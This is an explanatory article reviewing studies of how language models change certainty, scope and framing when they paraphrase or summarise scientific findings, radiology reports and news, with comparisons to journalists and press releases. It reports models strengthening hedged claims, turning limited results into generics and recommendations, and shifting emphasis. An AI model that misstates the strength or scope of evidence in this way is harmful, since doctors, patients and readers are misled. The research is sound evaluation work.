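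Averages over hundreds of pairs are more reliable, provided that the judge's mistakes don't all go in the same direction. In an earlier test with a simpler prompt, the researchers gave the judge sets of 100 pairs in which they had lowered the certainty, raised it or left it unchanged. The judge detected 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases, but it also reported a change in 13 of the pairs that were meant to be equal, including nine increases. The researchers themselves agreed poorly about which pairs were equal, so some of the 13 may not be mistakes. Even so, errors like these could account for most of a measured rate near 13%, but not for most of a rate of 50% or more.

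### How often models change certainty

In the main test, five models were given 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They either paraphrased the findings or rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*, and either paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for a patient. Each figure below is the share of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source.

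| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

These rates are high for a task as simple as restating one sentence, but most of the changes were slight. Counting only the "clearly" verdicts lowers the rates for news to between 4.3% and 15.6%. These lower figures probably matter more to a company deciding whether to let a model write its research summaries, but the slight changes can also help show whether models tend to shift certainty in one direction.

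Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology had lower rates because a model's training data may have included similar scientific claims, leading it to fall back on familiar wording, but would have included nothing about a particular patient. The instructions could also explain some of the gap. The prompt for paraphrasing science included the instruction to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", which pushes models to replace a "may" they could have kept. The radiology prompt contained no such rule, and the one for patients required models to preserve all clinical information. A fair comparison of the two fields would need the same instructions for both.

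Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On scientific findings, the exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, and Llama was the only model that lowered it more often than it raised it. Lowering certainty can also mislead. One paper reported the "remarkable efficacy" of a way of delivering drugs to ovarian tumours, but Haiku's news version said that it "shows promise". This is weaker than what the researchers claimed, though many editors would prefer it.

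Some increase in certainty is unavoidable if the sources are full of hedges, because a tentative sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose. To allow for this, the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. Among scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the tentative sentences but lowered that of only 20–50% of the confident ones. Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already confident. Haiku turned "a statistically significant difference" between two groups into "substantially superior" ratings for one of them, although a statistically significant difference can be small.

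### Larger models

Small models are cheap and common, but people who care about accuracy may choose larger ones. Belem and colleagues repeated the news test with larger models from three of the companies. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
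| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The larger Claude models changed certainty less often than the smaller ones, almost entirely because they raised it less often. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as its smallest version, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. On radiology, though, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 16.2% of paraphrases and lowered it in about 3%, so the usual warning that AI makes science sound too sure fits the model there but not on this task.

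Model size made no consistent difference in radiology. Opus changed 27.4% of the sentences, only slightly fewer than Haiku's 29.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, so its scores might have been biased towards its own writing, but an older classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order. The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2026, and all three companies now offer newer models.

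### Whole documents and repeated rewriting

People give models whole documents more often than single sentences. Belem and colleagues had the five original models paraphrase 500 abstracts from 2020 and also summarise each in one sentence. The judge matched each finding in the abstract with its counterpart in the rewrite, then compared the two. Between 15% and 25% of the matched findings changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full radiology reports, only 2–5% of sentences changed in certainty.

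The rates are lower than for single sentences, but they are per finding rather than per rewrite. If changes were independent, a 20% rate per finding would mean that about two-thirds of rewrites with five findings contained at least one change. The strong lean towards certainty is more striking but rests on weaker evidence. The researchers didn't check this version of the judge against human ratings, and they call the results initial evidence. The figures also combine paraphrases with one-sentence summaries, so they don't show how much of the change came from compression.

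Text can also pass through a model more than once, for example when one person uses AI to shorten a report and a colleague then uses it to simplify the result. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and compared every version with the original. In science, most of the change in certainty happened in the first round, but in radiology the share of sentences that sounded more certain kept growing. Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

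Each step in such a chain can look harmless, so an editor who compared each version only with the one before might approve them all. One report described an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia". In later versions, "infiltrates are suggested by" the opacity, and then "infiltration is evidenced by" it. Radiology may be more prone to this because it has more hedges to lose, with 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words in these sources against 1.54 in the scientific findings. But the researchers chose half of the radiology sentences for their uncertainty, so ordinary reports, which are mostly plain observations, would probably drift less.

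### Why certainty tends to rise

Length can't fully explain why rewrites sound more certain than their sources. Shortening a text can remove hedges, just as it can remove attributions, and shorter rewrites did raise certainty more often. But when Belem and colleagues allowed for length and for how close the meaning stayed to the source, news rewriting still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did. Even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty in about 45–55% of cases.

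The researchers found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between how far a model supported or opposed a scientific claim and whether its rewrite strengthened or weakened that claim. This is evidence against the idea that models edit findings to fit their prior beliefs, at least for findings like these and for beliefs that a model will state when asked.

Genre conventions explain the evidence better. When asked to write like a journalist, Haiku and Gemini often opened with "Scientists have discovered" or "Researchers have discovered", whatever verb the paper used. GPT-5.4 nano tended to keep phrases such as "provide evidence that", and it had the lowest rate of change among the five original models. Science journalism is full of confident openings, and a model that has learned the style may use it for findings that don't justify that confidence. Genre conventions can't explain the changes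 in plain paraphrases of radiology reports, a genre with well-established ways of expressing doubt.

Post-training, in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, is another possible cause. Earlier research found that it made models sound more certain when answering questions, but Belem and colleagues didn't test its effect on rewriting. They found that telling a model to preserve the original level of certainty helped only partly.

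### Do journalists do it less?

Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on news sentences that journalists had written about the same scientific findings. Of these, 23.9% differed in certainty from the paper, compared with 44–75% of the models' news rewrites. The researchers warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists had different goals, may have known more about the research and didn't work from the models' instructions.

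The selection of the pairs probably favours the journalists too. The researchers used only findings whose human-written news version scored at least 4 out of 5 for matching the paper's content. This excluded human sentences that strayed far from the paper but kept every model's rewrite.

Wührl and colleagues got a much higher figure from the same collection of papers and news, plus some tweets. Their annotators, who all had degrees in relevant fields, judged that 60% of findings changed in certainty between the paper and the report. In news alone, 33% of findings became more certain, which is more than Belem and colleagues' total for changes in both directions. The annotators rated each text separately on a four-point scale and agreed only moderately, so some of these changes probably reflect disagreement between annotators. The study also left out reports that were almost identical to the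 paper, which would push the rate up. Because the estimates for human writers are as far apart as 24% and 60%, it isn't clear that the models did worse.

Researchers also disagree about whether journalists make findings sound more or less certain. Pei and Jurgens used a trained classifier to compare 6,586 findings in abstracts with their descriptions in the news, and found that the news versions sounded less certain. Belem and colleagues later tested related classifiers from the same project and found that they detected added doubt much better than added confidence. If Pei and Jurgens's classifier has the same weakness, it could have missed some of the journalists' exaggerations.

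### Exaggeration in press releases

Journalists often work from press releases, which already contain some of the exaggeration. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 health-related press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. Forty percent of the press releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, and 36% of the releases about studies of animals or cells drew conclusions about people that went beyond the paper's.

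Their measure of causal claims is the closest they come to measuring expressed certainty. It ranks statements from "associated with" through "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases", so a step up the scale can remove a hedge, turn a correlation into a cause, or both. By this measure, 33% of the press releases about correlational studies made a stronger claim than the paper. When the press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

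Later studies found broadly the same pattern for causal claims. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found a lower rate, 21%, in press releases from scientific journals. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with material from 2014 and 2015, and found stronger causal claims in 27% of press releases and 49% of news stories. Unlike the original, it found no link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in the news, perhaps because advice is hard to judge. For example, a press officer who adds a warning not to eat too much chocolate goes beyond the paper without really exaggerating it.

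Some of these steps up the scale may not matter to readers. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people didn't consistently rank "might cause" above "linked to" or "associated with", though they did see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger. When researchers reanalysed the 2011 press releases and counted only those two stronger forms, the rate was 19% rather than 33%. The slight changes in Belem and colleagues' results may not matter to readers either, since a difference that a judge can detect when comparing two versions may not affect what someone believes after reading one.

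The British studies found no clear evidence that press officers get more coverage by exaggerating. In the 2014 study, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to news stories, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues found that exaggerated press releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Caveats did not measurably reduce coverage in the British data, and journalists were much more likely to include a caveat if the press release had one. A writer who asks a model to turn a paper into a press release therefore has little reason to let it drop the hedges.

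Causal overstatements in British press releases fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the first study came out. Bratton and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, and that the rate in 2014 may have been unusually high.

### Abstracts and the papers behind them

All these comparisons depend on what counts as the source. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a chatbot asked about one may have only the abstract. Thelwall tested whether abstracts sound more certain than the papers they summarise. He gave thousands of full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion had the lowest average in six of the journals, which covered fields such as healthcare, chemistry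 and electronics. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

This makes sense, because researchers usually explain what could be wrong with their results in the discussion, and an abstract has little room for that. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one model and one publisher, and many articles dropped out because they lacked one of the three sections. Thelwall did not check the ratings against human ones, arguing that the model's reading is what matters, since the model will pass the finding on. That argument works for GPT-OSS 120B, but other models may read the sections differently, and it doesn't show that people would find the abstracts more certain.

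If abstracts generally hedge less than the full papers, a chatbot could reproduce every hedge in an abstract and still leave its user more confident than the full paper would. Comparing the answer with the abstract would not reveal the problem. A chatbot that also strengthened the abstract's claims would make them sound even more certain, though none of these studies followed a claim from full paper to abstract to chatbot answer.

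Access to the full text would not always help, because the paper itself may overstate its findings. Bratton and colleagues examined the strongest statements in the abstracts and discussions of 168 health papers based on correlational data and found that about 40% of the papers made a causal claim.

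## Findings stated more broadly than the study allows

A rewrite can keep every hedge in its source and still claim too much. In the invented asthma study, the authors tested drug X on 84 adults with mild asthma and said that it "may help some patients". Suppose a summary says that it "may help people with asthma". This keeps the "may" but extends the claim to children and people with severe asthma, who weren't in the study. An editor who checked only for lost hedges would approve the sentence.

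The wider version is a generic, a claim about a whole category that gives no quantity, such as "Statins reduce heart attacks." Generics are hard to disprove because they don't specify whether they apply to some, most or all of the category. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, point out that a single caesarean disproves the claim that all women give birth vaginally, but not the generic claim that women give birth vaginally. They also cite experiments with made-up animals in which people accepted generics on very little evidence.

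### Three ways a claim can widen

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three changes in models' summaries. The examples below are theirs.

| Change | Source | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Limited claim to generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3 70B) |
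| Past tense to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Drinking it "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Description to recommendation | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" in people who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

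Changing the coffee study's past tense to the present turns a result about the people who took part into a general claim about coffee. The diet example changes less, because the source was already close to giving advice. Rewriting a past-tense result as a generic makes two of these changes at once, since a generic is by definition in the present tense.

In a more serious case, the source reported that either of two once-weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. The summary has the right patients but omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, so a doctor could take it as support for years of treatment.

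### How Peters and Chin-Yee tested the models

The researchers collected 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. They added 100 full articles reporting clinical studies. Ten models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and a few of them also wrote 600 summaries of the articles. Four of the ten were in wide use when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers tested the other six in March 2025.

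Two researchers labelled each text "generalised" if it stated any result as a generic claim, in the present tense or as a recommendation, and "restricted" otherwise. A third, who didn't know where the texts came from, labelled 100 of them and agreed closely with the others (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers judged only whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether a broad conclusion was true or justified by the evidence.

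The "generalised" label depends heavily on tense. In the paper's breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. A summary can therefore get the label just for changing "reduced" to "reduces". A summary that says "drug X helped people with asthma" can avoid the label because it is in the past tense, even though the claim is too broad for a study of 84 adults with mild asthma.

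### What the 26–73% means

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These figures come from summaries of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries had one, and the difference of 26 is the bottom of the range. The top comes from LLaMA 3.3 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, which made it overgeneralise more. The table gives each model's result for the simple request.

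| Model | Group | Generalised summaries, out of 100 | Difference from the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Newer | 89 | +69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 65 | +45 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Older | 51 | +31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 50 | +30 |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 46 | +26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 41 | +21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 40 | +20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 34 | +14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 31 | +11 |
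| Claude 2 | Older | 19 | −1 |

The differences slightly understate how often models broadened a conclusion, because each summary that narrowed one offsets a summary that broadened one. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 conclusions and narrowed two. Only 80 abstracts had a restricted conclusion that could be broadened, so it broadened 89% of them.

The range doesn't apply to science in general. The paper's totals imply that 88 of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals were already generalised, which left models little to broaden. The researchers tested only the four older models on these abstracts, and 83 to 91 of each model's summaries were generalised. Nearly all the net broadening by these models was in medicine, where leading journals tend to report results in the past tense.

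### Which models did best

The Claude models stayed closest to their sources, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarising science because their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts, and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's difference from the abstracts narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064), while ChatGPT-4.5's narrowly met it (p = 0.047). Neither met the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set for this analysis. A sample of 100 abstracts is too small to distinguish between models with such similar results.

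Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA fits this pattern, and each Claude model had a higher total than the one before, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. On the simple request, the trend comes almost entirely from LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o. Without them, the newer models average 39.5 generalised summaries and the older ones 38.5. DeepSeek's total rose to 87 with the prompt about inaccuracies, so the prompt can matter as much as the age of the model.

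### The comparison with expert summaries

The researchers compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. It had covered all 100 of the full articles. The experts' summaries were about as likely as the articles to contain a generalised conclusion. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

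The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The medical abstract results show how this differs from comparing how often the outcome happens in each group.

| | Generalised | Restricted | Odds | Odds ratio | Times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
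| DeepSeek | 46 | 54 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 2.30 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 35 | 1.86 | 7.4 | 3.25 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 11 | 8.09 | 32.4 | 4.45 |

When an outcome is rare, the last two columns nearly match. As it becomes more common, the odds ratio grows much faster because it divides by the shrinking number of restricted texts. The paper reports an odds ratio of 39 for LLaMA 3.3, from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors, and describes this as 39 times more likely. But LLaMA 3.3 can't have generalised 39 times as often as the abstracts. Since 20 of the 100 abstracts already generalised, no language model could do so more than five times as often.

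The same caution applies to the odds ratio of 4.85. If 2% of the experts' summaries were generalised, about 9% of the models' summaries would be, which is 4.5 times as often. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalised, as in the medical abstracts, the models' share would be about 55%, or 2.7 times as often.

News coverage omitted these distinctions. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that chatbots were "five times more likely" than experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts used only the 600 summaries of full articles. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release from Peters's own university, Utrecht, said that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured whether conclusions were broader than the source,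 not whether they were inaccurate, and the 73% came from one model with one prompt.

The figure of 4.85 also combines very different results. Four of the six sets of model summaries came from versions of GPT-4, with odds ratios between about 2 and 6.5 relative to the experts. ChatGPT-4o's was 17 and DeepSeek's was 29. The researchers didn't include Claude, so the comparison doesn't show how the best models compare with experts. Specialists writing for doctors also don't represent everyone who writes about science. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers may generalise more, which seems likely given how often British press releases overstated causal claims.

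### Evidence on newer models

Companies have since replaced all ten models, and there is little evidence about their successors. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch reports giving Peters and Chin-Yee's paper to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the study's three prompts. The generalisations the study had flagged did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this an anecdotal check, and a test on one article can't show whether the problem has shrunk.

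In a related test, *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, November 2026) examined whether current models notice a changed claim when they check a rewrite. Each of 80 passages contained one planted change, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and four models judged whether the passage kept its meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, and 60 of 77 when another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences. It approved one of the reworded passages even though it had noticed a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

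The other three models also made more mistakes after rewording, though a short checklist of what to look for prevented most of them. Only 29 of the 80 changes concerned quantity or frequency, and the rest concerned certainty or precision. The test suggests that people shouldn't rely on a second model to tell them whether a summary "preserves the meaning", but it doesn't show how often current models widen findings in their own summaries.

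### Is a generic a mistake?

Grawitch's main objection is that many of these changes may not be errors. Readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, and scientists commonly use generics to do that. If an abstract states that participants "reported lower anxiety after the intervention", a summary saying that the intervention "reduces anxiety" may only state what most readers would infer. Grawitch also argues that abstracts in elite journals are deliberately cautious, while discussion sections often generalise much further. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far summaries depart from the wording of abstracts, but could not separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

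The 88 generalised abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals show that generalised conclusions are normal in some of the most respected journals in science. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that evidence can justify a generic claim, and that the public wants to know what a result means for people now. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the source's claims without any change in scope.

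The point about abstracts is weaker, because cautious abstracts can't explain the whole effect. When models summarised full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were still 6.72 times those for the articles themselves. It is also doubtful that discussion sections are generally bolder than abstracts. Thelwall found that abstracts were bolder in most journals, although he measured the strength of claims, not their scope.

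Which limits a summary should state still depends on its purpose. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of model-written summaries of clinical trials, defines faithfulness separately for three audiences. Clinicians need accurate information on dosing and on which patients the trial accepted. Patients need a fair comparison of risks and benefits, without unsupported claims. Payers, who decide which treatments to cover, need the main outcome and its statistical significance. Under these definitions, omitting dulaglutide's doses is a worse fault in a summary for clinicians than in one for patients. But a patient who reads only that the drug is "effective and safe" still learns too little about what the trial tested.

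### How different readers understand generics

The shorthand defence works only if readers supply the missing limits themselves. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Participants read 18 one-sentence findings, some as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge, and rated how widely each applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

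Laypeople read generics more broadly than experts in the relevant fields did. On a five-point scale, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 lower. The models' ratings were higher than laypeople's, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. These differences are modest, but they mean that a scientist who writes "statins reduce heart attacks" with certain patients in mind can't assume the public will think of the same patients.

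Experts rated a generic and its past-tense version further apart than laypeople did. The gap was wider by about half a point among psychologists and a quarter of a point among biomedical researchers. This is evidence against the view that generics work well between experts because they know the limits of research in their field and take them into account. If they did, they should have rated the two versions about the same. Peters and colleagues conclude that experts notice how broad a generic is and distrust it. Some experts may also have known the particular findings, but the study didn't measure this.

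The participants also chose the wording they thought best for a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic version, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version 52% of the time, explaining in one answer that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek usually chose "suggests", as people did, so not all models prefer generics. A model's answer to a survey also doesn't show how it would write a summary.

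The study also gives Grawitch's objection some support, because laypeople read past-tense findings almost as broadly as generic ones. Clelland and Haigh found no difference between generic and past-tense headlines, and generic headlines were rated only slightly broader than those with "some". Peters and Chin-Yee's label depends heavily on tense, so many of the summaries they counted as overgeneralised may have left lay readers with much the same belief as the original would have.

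That is a reason to focus less on verb tense and more on stating limits explicitly. Clelland and Haigh advise writers to make clear that a finding isn't universal. For the asthma study, changing "drug X helps people with asthma" to "drug X helped people with asthma" would probably not help a lay reader much. Writing "Drug X may help some adults with mild asthma, but the study lasted only eight weeks" would show the parent of an asthmatic child that the study didn't cover children, and an adult patient that it didn't test long-term use.

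## Changes of emphasis and framing

A rewrite can give readers a different view of what happened than the source does, even when the source supports every sentence. The difference can come from which facts the rewrite includes, their order, how much space each one gets, and the tone. Checking each sentence against the source would not reveal it.

### How emphasis changes

Suppose a local newspaper reports:

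> The council closed the Mill Road library in March because visits had fallen by a third since 2019. It will spend the savings on home care. Staff and 400 residents had signed a petition against the closure.

Each rewrite below changes the emphasis in a different way.

| Change | Rewrite | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The council closed the Mill Road library in March because visits had fallen by a third since 2019. It will spend the savings on home care. | Nobody objected. |
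| Reordering | Staff and 400 residents signed a petition against closing the Mill Road library. The council closed it in March because visits had fallen by a third since 2019, and will spend the savings on home care. | The protest is the main news. |
| Changed sentiment | The council **axed** the Mill Road library in March because visits had **slumped** by a third since 2019. It will spend the savings on home care. Staff and 400 residents had signed a petition against the closure. | The closure was harsh. |
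| Framing | The council is moving money from a library that fewer people were using to care for people at home, despite a petition from staff and 400 residents. | The council made a sensible choice. |

Even a partial omission can change what a reader concludes. If a report gives five arguments for a closure and five against, a summary that includes four for and one against makes the case look much more one-sided than it was.

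Sentiment is how positive or negative a text sounds. Framing is broader, because a writer can favour one interpretation through omission, order, tone or other means. The last rewrite has no emotional words and mentions every party, but it presents the closure as a decision about priorities. The source equally supports presenting it as a conflict, as in "The council overrode staff and 400 residents to close a library". Researchers often measure sentiment and call it framing, so a low rate of "framing changes" may only mean that the tone stayed the same.

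### Framing in news summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (2026) measured how often models' news summaries favour an interpretation. Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems, and one-sentence summaries that people had written for the same articles. One human summary reports a study's finding that some burgers and sausages in South Africa were really donkey, water buffalo or goat meat. A model's version begins, "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal", which tells the reader how serious the matter is and leaves out the study.

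A jury of three models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. A summary could count as framed for evaluative wording, blame or selective emphasis. To check the jury, an expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the model-written summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The jury agreed fairly well with the experts, with a kappa of about 0.62.

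The jury's errors went in both directions. The experts agreed with 77.8% of its "framed" labels, but they also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries it had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore replaced a simple count with a calibrated rate:

calibrated rate = 0.778 × share flagged + 0.163 × share not flagged

If the jury flags 40 of a system's 100 summaries, the flagged ones contribute 40 × 0.778 = 31.1 and the other 60 contribute 60 × 0.163 = 9.8, which gives a calibrated rate of about 41%.

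This rate can range only from 16.3%, for a system with no flagged summaries, to 77.8%, for one with every summary flagged. The formula shrinks the differences between systems, since 10 extra flags per 100 summaries raise the rate by only about six points. That is reasonable if the jury makes the same errors for every system, but the jury probably misses fewer framed summaries from a system that seldom produces any. The experts labelled only model-written summaries, so applying the weights to human-written ones assumes that the jury judges both equally well.

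Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often had higher rates than the human summaries. Nearly all the large models exceeded the human rate of about 53% in political news, and many exceeded the human rate of 31% in health and science.

Size alone doesn't explain this. Within model families, larger versions tended to have slightly lower rates (r = −0.44). Small systems often had lower rates than people, but Pastorino and Moosavi suggest that some of the systems' summaries were too poor to convey any clear interpretation. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) made a clearer difference. Models fine-tuned on these BBC articles and summaries had lower rates than versions without that training, probably because they had learned to imitate the BBC's plainer style.

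The study's main limit is that the jury looked for framing in the summary and didn't measure how it had changed from the article. A faithful summary of an article that condemns a scandal may therefore count as framed, while a neutral summary of a slanted article counts as "not framed" even though the model changed the emphasis. For the South African story, the comparison shows that the model framed the news differently from the person who summarised it, but not whether "growing scandal" came from the article. The human summaries help a little because they cover the same articles, but the people who wrote them may have removed some of the slant. The systems ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, and newer models have replaced them all.

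### Comparing summaries with their sources

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini then labelled every source and summary positive, negative or neutral. The researchers counted the framing as changed when a summary's label differed from its source's, which happened in 21.86% of cases. This method measures sentiment, so it would miss the reordered library story unless the new order also made the text sound more negative.

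The researchers also tested whether summaries relied too heavily on the start of a text. They divided each source into thirds and used software to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each part. They counted 5.94% of summaries as biased towards the start, meaning that the score for the first third was at least 0.05 higher than for the middle third.

In the published version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the averages rose to 26.42% for changed framing and 10.12% for reliance on the start of the source. The whole increase came from two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, which the team added after a peer reviewer asked about them.

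| Model | Framing changed, interviews | Framing changed, reviews | Start favoured, interviews | Start favoured, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 26.2% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9% | 26.5% | 17.6% | 23.7% |

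Most changes were moderate. Among the first four models, reviews most often shifted from positive to neutral, and interviews from negative to neutral. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in less than 1% of interviews and in 2–4% of reviews.

Some of the measured changes may be labelling errors. When the researchers tested GPT-4o mini on 500 Amazon reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled the other 8% at random, up to 15% of source-summary pairs could have different labels without any change in sentiment, which is about the rate for the two Llama models on reviews. The real share is probably smaller, because a source and its summary are similar and GPT-4o mini would often mislabel both in the same way. Labelling errors also couldn't explain most of the 42–46% rates for Gemma and Qwen on interviews, unless GPT-4o mini was much less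 accurate on interviews than on reviews.

A single label also works poorly for mixed texts. One customer praised a Samsung tablet's apps, price and looks, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, so the pair counted as a change. The summary left out some of the praise, including the customer's remark that they still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. But it kept the decision to return the tablet, which a shopper might reasonably consider the most important part.

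The measure of how much a summary relies on the start of a text has similar problems. It leaves out the last third of the text. Its threshold of 0.05 was a simple rule of thumb, as Alessa and colleagues told reviewers. They also argued that every part of an interview is equally valid. The academic who oversaw the review disagreed, writing that if this were true, "there would be no point in summarization". An interview often opens by introducing the guest and the subject, so a good summary may well resemble the opening more than the middle. Comparing the models' summaries with human ones would help, but the study didn't do this, and the researchers accepted that they couldn't say whether models did better or worse than people.

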